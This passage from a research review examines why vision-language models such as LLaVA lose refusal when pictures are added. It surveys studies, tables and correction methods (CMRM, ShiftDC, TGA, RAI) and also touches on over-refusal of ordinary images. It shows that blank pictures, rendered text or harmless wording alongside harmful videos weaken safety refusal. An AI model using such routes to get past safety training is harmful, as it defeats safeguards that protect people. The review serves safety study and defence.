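Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested this on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on ShareGPT4V, which also joins a CLIP encoder to a Vicuna backbone. Their main test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the request doesn't depend on. They sent each request alone, with its original picture, with a blank picture, and with a copy of the original altered by random noise. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge the answers.

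| Unsafe rate on VLSafe (%) | Request alone | Blank picture | Noisy picture | Original picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 57.1 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the blank picture produced about 92% of the rise in the unsafe rate that the original pictures caused. In the 13B model, it raised the rate more than the originals did. The pictures' content can therefore explain little of the failure on these requests. When the researchers replaced each picture with a written caption, the 7B model's unsafe rate was only 5.5%, so adding content as text left refusal almost intact.

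The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. On 330 prompts written to get around safety training, the same 7B model gave unsafe answers to 12.7% without a picture and 23.9% with a blank one. In *VLM-GUARD*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 100 other harmful requests and a different judge, and found a rise from 15% to 34%. Adding a picture increased unsafe answers in all these results, but a rise of 55 points on one test and 11 on another doesn't support any general figure for the size of the increase.

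Even a blank picture adds hundreds of positions to the sequence and turns an ordinary chat message into a question that accompanies an image. The experiment rules out the picture's meaning as the main cause, but it doesn't show which of the remaining differences between a blank picture and no picture matters.

### The modality gap

Researchers who hold this view often trace the shift to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image vectors and text vectors occupy in a shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, described it in CLIP and similar models. For $n$ pictures with vectors $x_i$ and their captions with vectors $y_i$, all scaled to length 1, they define the gap as the difference between the two averages:

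$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

In CLIP, this vector has length 0.82. That is a large distance for a model whose training supposedly brings pictures and captions together, but CLIP's contrastive loss only asks for something weaker. In a batch of $N$ pairs, half of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

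and the other half does the same with pictures and captions exchanged. The fraction is large when picture $i$ is closer to its own caption than to the other captions. Suppose we add the same vector $c$ to every caption. Each score $x_i \cdot y_j$ then changes by $x_i \cdot c$, which is the same for all captions, so the fraction doesn't change at all. (CLIP rescales its vectors to length 1, so this holds only approximately in practice.) This half of the loss therefore puts little pressure on the model to close a gap that already exists.

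Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and that networks with different random weights have different cones. CLIP's image and text embeddings are therefore separated by a gap before training begins, and training tends to keep them apart. When the researchers moved the trained model's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose. They also trained one model from an ordinary start, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they nearly removed the initial gap in another model before training it, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

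The temperature $\tau$ helps explain why. CLIP's final value is 0.01, which multiplies every difference in similarity by 100, so a wrong caption that is only 0.02 more similar to the image gets about seven times the weight of the right one. In a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, some images were closer to the wrong captions, and keeping images and captions apart reduced the loss from these mistakes. The benefit disappeared when they removed the mismatched pairs. Fine-tuning CLIP at a much higher temperature narrowed or closed the gap.

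Researchers still disagree about the exact cause of the gap, though not about its existence. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including too little training and captions that omit much of what a picture shows. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap appears even in an idealised setting without several of the proposed causes. The paper proposes the name "contrastive gap" because the training method, rather than the difference between pictures and text, seems to produce it. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as common in CLIP-like models.

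The inference from CLIP's gap to refusal is weaker than it may look. Liang and colleagues measured a gap between CLIP's picture vectors and the vectors of CLIP's own text network, which LLaVA leaves out. Vicuna's word vectors were never in that space, so contrastive training can't directly explain why pictures and text separate inside Vicuna. A simpler explanation is that the projector's caption loss doesn't require visual tokens to lie near word vectors. A model with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, would be a useful test. If a blank picture weakened refusal in that model too, the effect would not require CLIP's gap.

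### Moving the hidden states back

Liu, Shang and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in the hidden state of the last input token at the backbone's top layer, which strongly influences how the answer begins. Requests with pictures and requests without them formed separate clusters. Separate clusters alone prove little, since a model could represent the two kinds of input differently and still refuse in both cases. To show that the separation affects refusal, researchers have to undo it and see whether refusal returns.

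Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), does this while the model is running and requires no training. The model processes the request $x$ with its picture, which gives the hidden state $h_o$, then with a meaningless picture ($h_c$), then with no picture ($h_t$). The corrected state is

$$h^{*} = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

The difference $h_t - h_c$ points from "request with an empty picture" to "request alone", so adding it should cancel the effect of merely including a picture. Applied with $\alpha = 1$ to the last token at every layer, CMRM cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%. A version that takes less compute, using one shared direction for all requests, cut it to 5.4%. CMRM slightly reduced ordinary ability, with accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, falling from 68.0% to about 66%.

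Part of this success follows from how the correction is calculated. If the attached picture is itself the meaningless one, then $h_o = h_c$ and the corrected state is exactly $h_t$, the state from which the model already refuses. For a real picture, $h^{*} = h_t + (h_o - h_c)$, which is the text state plus whatever the picture's content adds. Still, the result shows that the last token's hidden state controls refusal and that the content of these harmless pictures doesn't prevent it. On the prompts written to bypass safety training, the corrected model's unsafe rate was 4.6%, compared with 12.7% for the same requests as plain text. The correction therefore probably makes the model more inclined to refuse in general, rather than only restoring what the picture removed.

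Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, examined the direction of the shift. They paired each request and picture with a text version in which a caption replaced the picture, and computed a safety direction $s$ from the text versions. This is roughly a refusal direction with its sign reversed (harmless minus harmful), so a state further along $s$ represents the input as safer.

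In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a simple classifier trained on the text versions could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about 90% of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 60% on the versions with pictures, mostly because it labelled about 70% of the harmful requests as safe. The shift from text to picture had a cosine similarity with $s$ above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused.

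This finding supports the view but also changes it. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, though hidden states aren't random, so the proper baseline is higher. If images only moved the model into an unfamiliar region, there would be no reason for the shift to line up with "safe" in particular. Something about how the models process images must give the shift its direction.

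In many of these requests the picture carries the harm and the caption puts it into words, so the picture version could look safer because the model noticed less of the harm, rather than because it was in unfamiliar territory. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by also pairing harmful written requests with blank pictures, and they still found a shift towards "safe". This is good evidence that a picture's presence contributes to the shift, but the values for pictures with content probably reflect both effects.

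Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along $s$. If $x_{tt}$ is the hidden state for the text version and $x_{vl}$ the one for the version with the picture, the shift is $m = x_{vl} - x_{tt}$ and the corrected state is

$$\hat{x} = x_{vl} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

For a two-dimensional example, let $s = (1, 1)$, and suppose the model refuses when a state's inner product with $s$ is negative. Take $x_{tt} = (-3, 1)$ and $x_{vl} = (1, 3)$.

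1. The text version scores $-3 + 1 = -2$, so the model refuses. The picture version scores $1 + 3 = 4$, so it answers.
2. The shift is $m = (1, 3) - (-3, 1) = (4, 2)$.
3. Its inner product with $s$ is $4 + 2 = 6$, and $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 2$, so the part along $s$ is $3 \times (1, 1) = (3, 3)$.
4. The corrected state is $(1, 3) - (3, 3) = (-2, 0)$, which scores $-2$, and the model refuses again.

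The correction leaves the rest of the shift, $(1, -1)$, unchanged because it is at right angles to $s$. Zou and colleagues think this part holds the picture's content, and the models' scores on general picture tests barely changed. The corrected state always has the same score along $s$ as the text version, so the model should still treat a request with a harmless caption as harmless. On three sets of harmless questions, the share that the models misclassified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

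VLM-Guard, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues, takes its safety direction from the text-only backbone instead. (It is unrelated to VLGuard, a safety training dataset.) The researchers fed the backbone 64 harmful and 64 harmless "How to" questions, subtracted the hidden states in pairs and kept the main directions of difference. For a new request, their paper describes one operation that removes the part of the hidden state along these directions, and another that adds more of that part, but only when the hidden state already points towards "harmful". These operations work against each other, and the paper doesn't clearly explain how they combine, so it's hard to say which one produces the results.

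| Unsafe rate, LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Text only, uncorrected | With picture, uncorrected | With picture, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM: VLSafe, original pictures | 1.9 | 61.5 | 3.2 |
| CMRM: VLSafe, blank picture | 1.9 | 56.9 | 1.2 |
| ShiftDC: MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 49.2 | 45.4 | 38.0 |
| ShiftDC: MM-SafetyBench, rendered text | 49.2 | 69.3 | 39.7 |
| VLM-Guard: 100 written requests, blank picture | 15 | 34 | 6 |
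| VLM-Guard: 100 requests that need the picture | not applicable | 72 | 6 |

Most of ShiftDC's remaining failures come from requests that the model never refused as text, which helps explain why its results look weak next to the others. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 kinds of request, and Zou and colleagues give separate figures for eight of them. If the overall average weighs all 13 equally, the other five had an unsafe rate of about 92% as text. A method that restores text-based refusal can't help with those five, but across the other eight, ShiftDC lowered the unsafe rate for rendered text from about 53% to about 10%.

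The same benchmark also contains the result that is hardest to reconcile with the view. Generated pictures did not raise LLaVA-1.5-7B's average unsafe rate above the rate for text, and they changed the rate by between about −5 and +3 points in the four other models that Zou and colleagues tested. Rendered text raised it by about 19 to 25 points in all five. If any picture moves the model towards "safe", both kinds should have had an effect, so the kind of picture clearly matters more than the simple version of the view allows. The average does hide some variation, since generated pictures raised the rate for illegal activity from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered it for malware from 59.6% to 18.8%.

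VLM-Guard's results are also limited as evidence for this view because it lowered the unsafe rate for text-only requests from 15% to 4%. It therefore strengthens refusal generally and doesn't only repair damage from pictures. ShiftDC needs a caption of each picture to compute its correction, and the caption may state the harm in words. ECSO, an older defence that replaces pictures with captions, lowered the unsafe rate for rendered text to 43.0%, close to ShiftDC's 39.7%. Much of ShiftDC's benefit could therefore come from the caption rather than from correcting the shift.

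### Features from the wrong encoder layer

If unfamiliar input is the problem, less familiar input should weaken refusal further. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking LLaVA-1.5's image features from encoder layers that its training hadn't used. They kept the backbone, projector and picture the same. They paired harmless pictures with harmful written requests from three sources and measured how often the answers were harmful. To check ordinary ability, they also measured accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs.

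| Encoder layers used | Unsafe rate, custom requests (%) | Unsafe rate, AdvBench requests (%) | Unsafe rate, red-team requests (%) | VQA-v2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4 | 83.3 | 53.8 | 24.8 |
| 9–16 | 70.0 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| 17–24 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 48.6 | 74.1 |

The last group contains the layer that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses. On all three test sets, refusal of harmful requests was weakest with the earliest layers, where the model also understood pictures worst. This fits the blank-picture result. Bachu and colleagues conclude that features from unusual layers take the backbone outside what its safety training covered.

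The evidence for a steady trend is modest, though. The rates for the red-team requests hardly differ between layers, and the custom set has only ten requests, combined with ten pictures. The judge also counted an answer as harmful if it agreed to a request but gave no usable instructions, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored answers from the early layers higher than those from later ones. So answers from the early layers may agree to requests more often without containing more useful harmful content.

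When the researchers gave the backbone further safety training on features from the unusual layers, the average unsafe rate on the red-team requests fell from 50.6% to 10.5%, and accuracy on VQA-v2 stayed about the same. This shows that the backbone can learn to refuse when such features are present. It doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the failures, because extra safety training tends to make a model refuse more anyway. Safety training on features from the usual layer and then testing on the unusual ones would better show how far refusal extends.

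### Changed weights or an added picture

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) offer a rival explanation in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, where they argue that visual fine-tuning, rather than the picture, makes a backbone forget some of its refusal. They gave identical text, without pictures, to Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the unsafe rate rose from 3.3% to 6.5% after fine-tuning. On the unsafe questions of XSTest, which also measures over-refusal, it rose from 9.5% to 26.5%. The fine-tuned model also answered more of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous (91.2%, up from 74.0%), so it had become more likely to answer in general.

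An automatic classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as harmful, and Zong and colleagues retrained the model without them. The XSTest figure fell only to 22.5%, so harmful examples explain a minor part of the loss.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found a much larger effect in another backbone. They filtered unsafe text and pictures out of LLaVA's training data and used the rest to adapt LLaMA-2 Chat 7B. Its unsafe rate on text alone rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Over-refusal dropped from 68.0% to 19.6%, while general language ability hardly changed. The adapted model's unsafe rate on tests with pictures was 96.2%, but those tests used different questions, so the further rise may not be due to the pictures.

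Zong and colleagues tested the original backbone and the fine-tuned one on the same text, which isolates the effect of the changed weights. Liu, Shang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on the same requests with and without a blank picture, which isolates the effect of the picture because the weights are identical. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the changed weights reduced refusal by 3 to 17 points, depending on the test, while a blank picture reduced it by 55 points on VLSafe. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the 55-point drop, because the same fine-tuned weights refused nearly every VLSafe request without a picture. The adapted LLaMA-2, however, had largely stopped refusing text requests even without a picture. Both explanations can be true, and their relative importance can differ between backbones.

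They may also be connected in a way that neither comparison reveals. In LLaVA's visual training data, a picture comes with a caption or a question, and the correct output is an answer. The second stage of LLaVA-1.5 also includes text-only conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot exchanges. From this mixture, a model could learn to answer whenever it sees a picture, while still responding to text alone mostly as before. It would then refuse a harmful request sent alone but answer the same request sent with a blank picture, as Liu, Shang and colleagues observed. This would also explain why the shift points towards "safe". Pictures would then be a familiar cue to answer, rather than unfamiliar input.

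The shift towards "safe" can occur without retraining the backbone. Zou and colleagues examined hidden states in two models and found the shift in both, including MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained only the layer between the encoder and the backbone. However, MiniGPT-4's unsafe rate was no higher with generated pictures (48.0%) than with text (52.7%), so the shift alone may not be enough to break refusal. Freezing the backbone also doesn't entirely rule out learned compliance, because the caption loss rewards a projector for any visual tokens that make the backbone describe a picture, including tokens that make a refusal less likely.

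## The view that harmful meaning in a picture is not translated well enough to trigger refusal

The caption loss may also weaken refusal because it rewards only correct captions. A backbone might write "a man holding a gun" even though the gun's visual tokens don't produce the hidden states that the word "gun" would. On this view, the layers that start a refusal receive a version of the picture's meaning that is good enough for a description but too weak or distorted to be recognized as harmful. Whether refusal fails would then depend on what the picture shows and how well the projector conveys it, not on the mere presence of a picture.

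Projectors do rearrange the features they receive from encoders. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of each picture's nearest neighbours among the encoder's features remained its nearest neighbours after projection. About half did in LLaVA and in Idefics2, another adapted model. In LLaVA, the share of pictures with a match of the same bird species among their five closest also fell after projection, from 21.8% to 17.2%. But in Qwen2.5-VL, only about a tenth of the neighbours remained and the share with a match rose from 11.7% to 26.4%, so rearranging features doesn't have to destroy their meaning.

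Harmful content in a picture may also become recognisable too late to trigger refusal. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a linear projector between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen Gemma 2 backbone. The backbone's internal features matched the picture's content mainly in the middle and late layers. Refusal could fail this way if it starts before those layers.

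### Comparing pictures with their captions

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case for this view in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and captioned each one with LLaVA-NeXT. They then asked LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. A judge model decided whether each answer was toxic, and they counted non-toxic answers as refusals.

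LLaVA-1.6 refused 51.9% of the captions about guns but only 2.0% of the gun pictures. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the figures were 86.9% and 5.7%. Each vision-language model refused captions about as often as its text-only backbone did, so changes to the backbone's weights are unlikely to explain the gap.

To find where refusal starts, Xu and colleagues gave the models harmful captions with an instruction to apologise and decline if the input was toxic. They used the logit lens to turn the last token's hidden state at each layer $j$ into a distribution $P_j$ over next words. They then measured how much each word $x$ had gained since the previous layer:

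$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.02 between two layers, $D_j$ is ln 20, or about 3.0. The researchers define the start of refusal as the first layer where an apology word gains more than any other word in the vocabulary. The last token's attention to the harmful words in the caption also peaked around these layers. The researchers then blocked that attention in five layers at a time, and refusal fell most when the blocked layers were in the same part of the network.

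They then averaged the hidden states of each picture's tokens and of its caption's tokens, and compared the two averages at each layer. At the layers where refusal starts, the cosine similarity was well below CLIP's for the same pairs. This is weak evidence of poor translation, because cosine similarities from different networks have no common scale. Visual tokens at one layer can also resemble text from a later layer, as Krojer and colleagues found, and an average over hundreds of tokens can hide the few that represent the gun.

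In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues changed the hidden states directly by adding the caption's average hidden state to every visual token, again in five layers at a time. Refusal of harmful pictures rose, and it rose most when they did this in the layers where refusal starts. Those layers can therefore respond to a text-like signal at picture positions. But the added harmful meaning came from the caption, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it the picture had already conveyed.

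### Training with retrieved text

Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), the training method that Xu and colleagues propose, adds the requirement that the caption loss lacks. It uses LLaVA's usual training pictures and works as follows:

1. LLaVA-1.5-13B writes a caption for each training picture. A retrieval model also finds a related text among about 1.16 million, of which 5,000 are harmful texts that Vicuna-13B wrote.
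2. The model processes the caption alone, which gives an average hidden state $C_j$ at each layer.
3. The model processes the retrieved text, the picture and the instruction together, which gives the averages $R_j$ for the retrieved text and $I_j$ for the picture. The retrieved text comes first, so the picture's hidden states can draw on it.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce the usual loss on the answer plus a guide loss:

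$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \Big( -\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\big[1 + e^{-(\cos(I_j, C_j) - \cos(R_j, C_j))}\big] \Big)$$

The first term pulls the picture towards its caption at every layer. The second penalises the model when the retrieved text, which only partly matches the picture, is closer to the caption than the picture is. Suppose that at one layer the picture has a similarity of 0.4 to the caption and the retrieved text has a similarity of 0.5. The loss at that layer is −0.4 + ln(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.34. If training raises the picture's similarity to 0.6, the loss drops to about 0.04.

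| Refusal rate (%) | Mistral-7B, captions | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, pictures | TGA-7B, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.5 | 2.0 | 30.8 |
| Knives | 45.9 | 1.2 | 29.4 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 |
| Alcohol | 32.5 | 0.3 | 17.9 |
| Pornography | 27.5 | 1.1 | 20.7 |
| Cigarettes | 22.6 | 0.2 | 17.3 |
| Blood | 12.3 | 0.6 | 9.5 |

TGA-7B also uses Mistral-7B as its backbone. On average it refused about 21% of the pictures, compared with under 1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 34% for the backbone with captions. Xu and colleagues also adapted a backbone that had received more safety training on text alone, and the resulting model refused only about 8%.

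They compared TGA-7B's general ability with that of a LLaVA-1.5 they had rebuilt on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on ScienceQA rose from 67.9% to 71.7%, and the overall score on SEED-Bench, a broad test of visual understanding, barely changed (58.8 to 58.7). These tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless pictures, which matters because many of the "harmful" pictures are ordinary. In the paper's examples, TGA-7B refuses to describe a man sipping beer and a hand holding a cigarette, so some of its safety gain may be over-refusal.

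TGA is still good evidence that training a model to represent pictures like their captions inside the backbone transfers some refusal to pictures. It is less clear that the training works by translating harmful meanings better, because the retrieval collection contained harmful texts and guiding all pictures towards text could also correct a general shift.

### Strengthening the tokens that carry risk

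In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the lost signal in individual visual tokens by measuring the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state and the backbone's input vectors for nine words or labels, including "violence", "fraud" and "weapons". In Qwen2-VL, visual tokens from requests the model answered were less similar to the harmful words than tokens from requests it refused. The difference was slight in the early layers and grew with depth.

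Wang and colleagues blame the projector, but it acts before the first layer, so its errors should already be visible there. Their prompt template also puts the request before the picture, so the visual tokens can take in some of the request's meaning through attention, and the growing difference may partly reflect the request. Finally, the study compares refused pictures with answered ones, not pictures with their captions. A visual token for a forged bank card may resemble "card" much more than "fraud", but the word "card" in a caption would too.

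Their method, RAI, selects the visual tokens whose similarity to at least one harmful word exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It then changes each selected token $h_v$ once, before the backbone's first layer:

$$h'_v = h_v + \sum_{k:\, s_{v,k} > \tau} s_{v,k}\,\frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k\rVert}$$

Here $u_k$ is the vector for harmful word $k$ and $s_{v,k}$ is its cosine similarity to the token. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens gave most of the benefit, and changing more made the model worse at perceiving pictures.

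On MM-SafetyBench, Qwen2-VL-7B's average unsafe rate fell from 49.4% to 4.7%, according to the paper's detailed results, though its discussion gives the final rate as 0.00%. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 7.5% to zero. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, fell by at most 0.4 points in the three models tested.

These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change. In the paper's illustration, a token has a similarity of 0.08 to "fraud", and the method adds a vector of length 0.08. If the token has length 1, its similarity to "fraud" roughly doubles to 0.16, but if it has length 50, the similarity rises only to 0.082. Visual tokens are often much longer than word vectors, so in many models the similarity would barely rise.

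RAI also works when the picture has no harmful meaning to strengthen. With blank pictures and one type of manipulative written request, it cut LLaVA-1.6-7B's rate of unsafe responses from 82.0% to 6.6%. A method that only restored a picture's lost meaning should have had no effect there, so RAI probably encourages refusal in general. Wang and colleagues also gave every model safety instructions listing categories of harm, and they didn't measure over-refusal.

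Another reason some of the results need independent replication is that the unsafe rates fall by a constant proportion, which separate measurements would almost never produce. In DeepSeek-VL-7B, all 18 unsafe rates with RAI are 15.3% of the original rates, allowing for rounding. In Qwen2-VL, all 18 rates for the rival method ShiftDC are 30% of the originals.

### Predictions that separate failed translation from a general shift

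Blank pictures caused most of the failures that Liu and colleagues measured on VLSafe. Poor translation can't explain those failures, because a blank picture has no harmful meaning to translate. At best, the view applies to requests in which the picture supplies the harm. Blank pictures can also make a model refuse more. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), adding one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound harmful from 12% to 63%, which neither view predicts.

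A better caption should also restore refusal. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, tested this with their captioning defence, ECSO. If the model judges its own first answer harmful, it captions the picture with the question in mind and answers again from the caption alone. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the unsafe rate on rendered text from 51.9% to 9.7% across eight categories of MM-SafetyBench. (The first figure comes from the category rates, which don't match the average printed in the paper.)

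Replacing the picture with a caption doesn't separate the two views, because it also removes any general shift the picture causes. A more useful test keeps the picture and adds the caption. If only the meaning was missing, the model should then refuse as often as it does with the caption alone. Gou and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 14.4% on VLSafe with both, compared with 8.2% with the caption alone, and the difference was larger on MM-SafetyBench. The picture therefore weakened refusal even when its content was also available as text. The rate with both was still far below the original rate of about 80%, but VLSafe's pictures are harmless, so their captions had no harmful meaning to restore. An instruction to answer in a "harmless and ethical" way probably accounts for much of the improvement.

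In *ETA*, Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) tried a cruder translation, replacing each visual token with the nearest word vector. This turned some offensive pictures into harmful words, but the unsafe rate fell by only 7%. Nearest words are often poor translations, so this result is stronger evidence that closeness to the vocabulary has limited benefit than that the view is wrong.

On this view, failures to refuse should also vary by concept, since some concepts are translated from pictures better than others. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports early alignment in Gemma for animals and seasons but almost none for famous people and nationalities. Refusal rates don't clearly follow such differences. LLaVA-1.6 refused almost no pictures in any of Xu and colleagues' seven categories. TGA-7B's rates varied, but in every category they were 53 to 77% of the backbone's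 rates for captions, so much of the variation comes from how often the backbone refuses each subject in text.

Results vary more across Gou and colleagues' categories. With rendered text, LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate rose from 5.1% to 77.3% for illegal activity but only from 2.5% to 13.1% for economic harm. Both sets of images showed the harm as written words, and there is no obvious reason why the projector would convey one set so much better. Questions about economic harm may instead have more harmless answers. A proper test would measure how well each concept reaches the backbone and check whether that predicts refusal, comparing only concepts that the backbone refuses equally often in text.

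### Readable tokens and missing danger

Most visual tokens are readable with LatentLens, which rules out the strongest version of this view, that pictures reach the backbone as something close to noise. But readable tokens can still fail to convey the danger. In a photograph of a child reaching for a bottle of bleach, one token may be readable as "bottle" and another as "child", while the danger depends on what the bottle contains and what the child is about to do. These words are harmless individually in text too, but the backbone has learned from a vast amount of text to combine their meanings. It may be worse at combining the same meanings when they come from visual tokens.

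A model needs some of a picture's harmful meaning to give a harmful answer, so translation can't lose all of it. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 missed the harmful meaning of a generated picture and gave harmless advice about a computer project. Across the eight categories, its unsafe rate was 15.0% with generated pictures and 51.9% with rendered text, which should be the easiest kind of picture to translate into words. Poor translation can explain the higher rate only if the words reach the layers that write the answer but don't properly reach those that start a refusal. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), ten other models refused 61 to 100% of pictures with harmful rendered text and 10 to 93% of natural harmful pictures, which fits the view better.

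The harmful meaning may also reach the point where refusal begins but be small compared with everything else the picture adds to the hidden state. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed refusal directions from text in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. Harmful and harmless pictures had nearly the same cosine similarity to these directions. After they subtracted the average hidden state for plain coloured pictures, the two groups separated, with harmful pictures on the refusal side. Subtracting the same vector from every state can't create a difference along the refusal direction, so the difference must already have been there.

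This suggests that the signal is weak rather than missing. It also makes the two views harder to distinguish, because the large shared component that hides the signal is a general effect of adding a picture. Poor understanding may also be only part of the problem. *V-DEAL* (2026) found that harmful videos moved hidden states towards refusal less than harmful text did, and that poor understanding of the videos didn't fully explain the difference.

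## The view that the model recognises the harm but refusal depends on words

A model may also understand harmful visual content well and answer anyway. Suppose a user uploads a video of a woman slipping goods into her coat in a shop and asks, "How does she make it look so natural?" The model could describe the theft if asked, but the question contains no harmful words, and nearly all the refusals in the model's training followed requests that contained them. On this account, the backbone receives the harm and represents it correctly, but only harmful wording triggers a refusal.

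Safety training on text gives good reason to expect refusal to depend on words. In a text example the harm is always in the words, so two rules fit the training data equally well: refuse when helping would cause harm, or refuse when a request is worded like the harmful requests in training. Visual training may then favour the second rule, because it pairs pictures with questions and rewards answers. This would explain how a model can give a harmful answer that draws on details of a picture, which is hard to explain if pictures are poorly translated. It also fits the finding in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depended mainly on the question rather than the picture.

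### Harmful videos with harmless questions

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested this account on six models that accept video, using eight frames from each of 5,020 harmful videos. They sent the models a harmful question alone, a harmless question alone, and each kind of question with a harmful video. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as harmful, a refusal or safe.

With harmful videos, changing the question from harmful to harmless cut the average refusal rate from 53% to 14% and raised the average unsafe rate from 35.8% to 48.3%. The unsafe rate rose in five of the six models. The wording therefore strongly affects refusal even when the footage is the same. But wording can't fully explain refusal, because the models refused 77% of the harmful questions without a video and only 53% with a harmful one. The experiment had no harmless videos, so it can't show how much of that drop came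 from the footage's content and how much from the presence of any video.

To measure understanding separately, Zhang and colleagues gave the models a neutral prompt that asked for a summary and for labels such as the setting, the number of people and whether a weapon was visible. They compared the results with a stronger model's. Average accuracy on four labels ranged from 81% to 96%, excluding refusals and unusable outputs. These labels are weak evidence that the models recognised harm. For visible weapons, accuracy was at least 96% in every model, but a score that gives rare labels equal weight was only 0.73 to 0.81 out of 1. The high accuracy may partly come from correctly answering "none" for the many videos without weapons.

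A further test on 300 videos is more relevant because it measured whether the models recognised the harmful intent. About 90% of their 1,800 responses at least partly matched the reference explanation. This is good evidence that the models can recognise most of the harm when a prompt directs them to it. It doesn't show that they recognised it while answering the harmless question, when nothing directed them to look for it.

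*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a way to check this from the model's answer. One judge decides whether the answer shows awareness of the harm, and a separate judgement covers whether it refuses. An answer that shows awareness but helps anyway counts as "informed compliance", which is the behaviour this view predicts. The method can miss cases because a model may represent a danger internally without mentioning it.

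### How strongly a video activates the refusal direction

Zhang and colleagues then looked inside the models. They computed a refusal direction from two other safety tests, XSTest and MM-SafetyBench, which they considered suitable for studying refusal. For each layer $l$, the direction $w^l$ is the usual difference between the average hidden states for refusals and for other answers, here taken at the last text token and scaled to length 1. They chose the four layers that best separated refusals from other answers in those tests. A new request's refusal score is the average of its inner products with $w^l$ at the four layers:

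$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} h^{l_j} \cdot w^{l_j}$$

Scores are comparable only within a model. Each cell below gives the average score, followed by the share of requests that the model refused.

| Model | Harmless question alone | Harmful question alone | Harmful video, harmless question | Harmful video, harmful question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | −0.06 (91%) | 0.08 (83%) | −0.15 (14%) | −0.09 (56%) |
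| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.11 (57%) | 0.01 (77%) | −0.13 (20%) | −0.12 (62%) |
| InternVideo2.5 | 18.2 (22%) | 30.9 (82%) | 20.7 (19%) | 27.3 (54%) |
| InternVL3.5 | −19.3 (36%) | 3.7 (83%) | −0.2 (10%) | 30.2 (53%) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −8.1 (7%) | 42.0 (65%) | 10.8 (19%) | 49.3 (70%) |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 4.2 (36%) | 23.9 (73%) | 9.7 (3%) | 16.9 (24%) |

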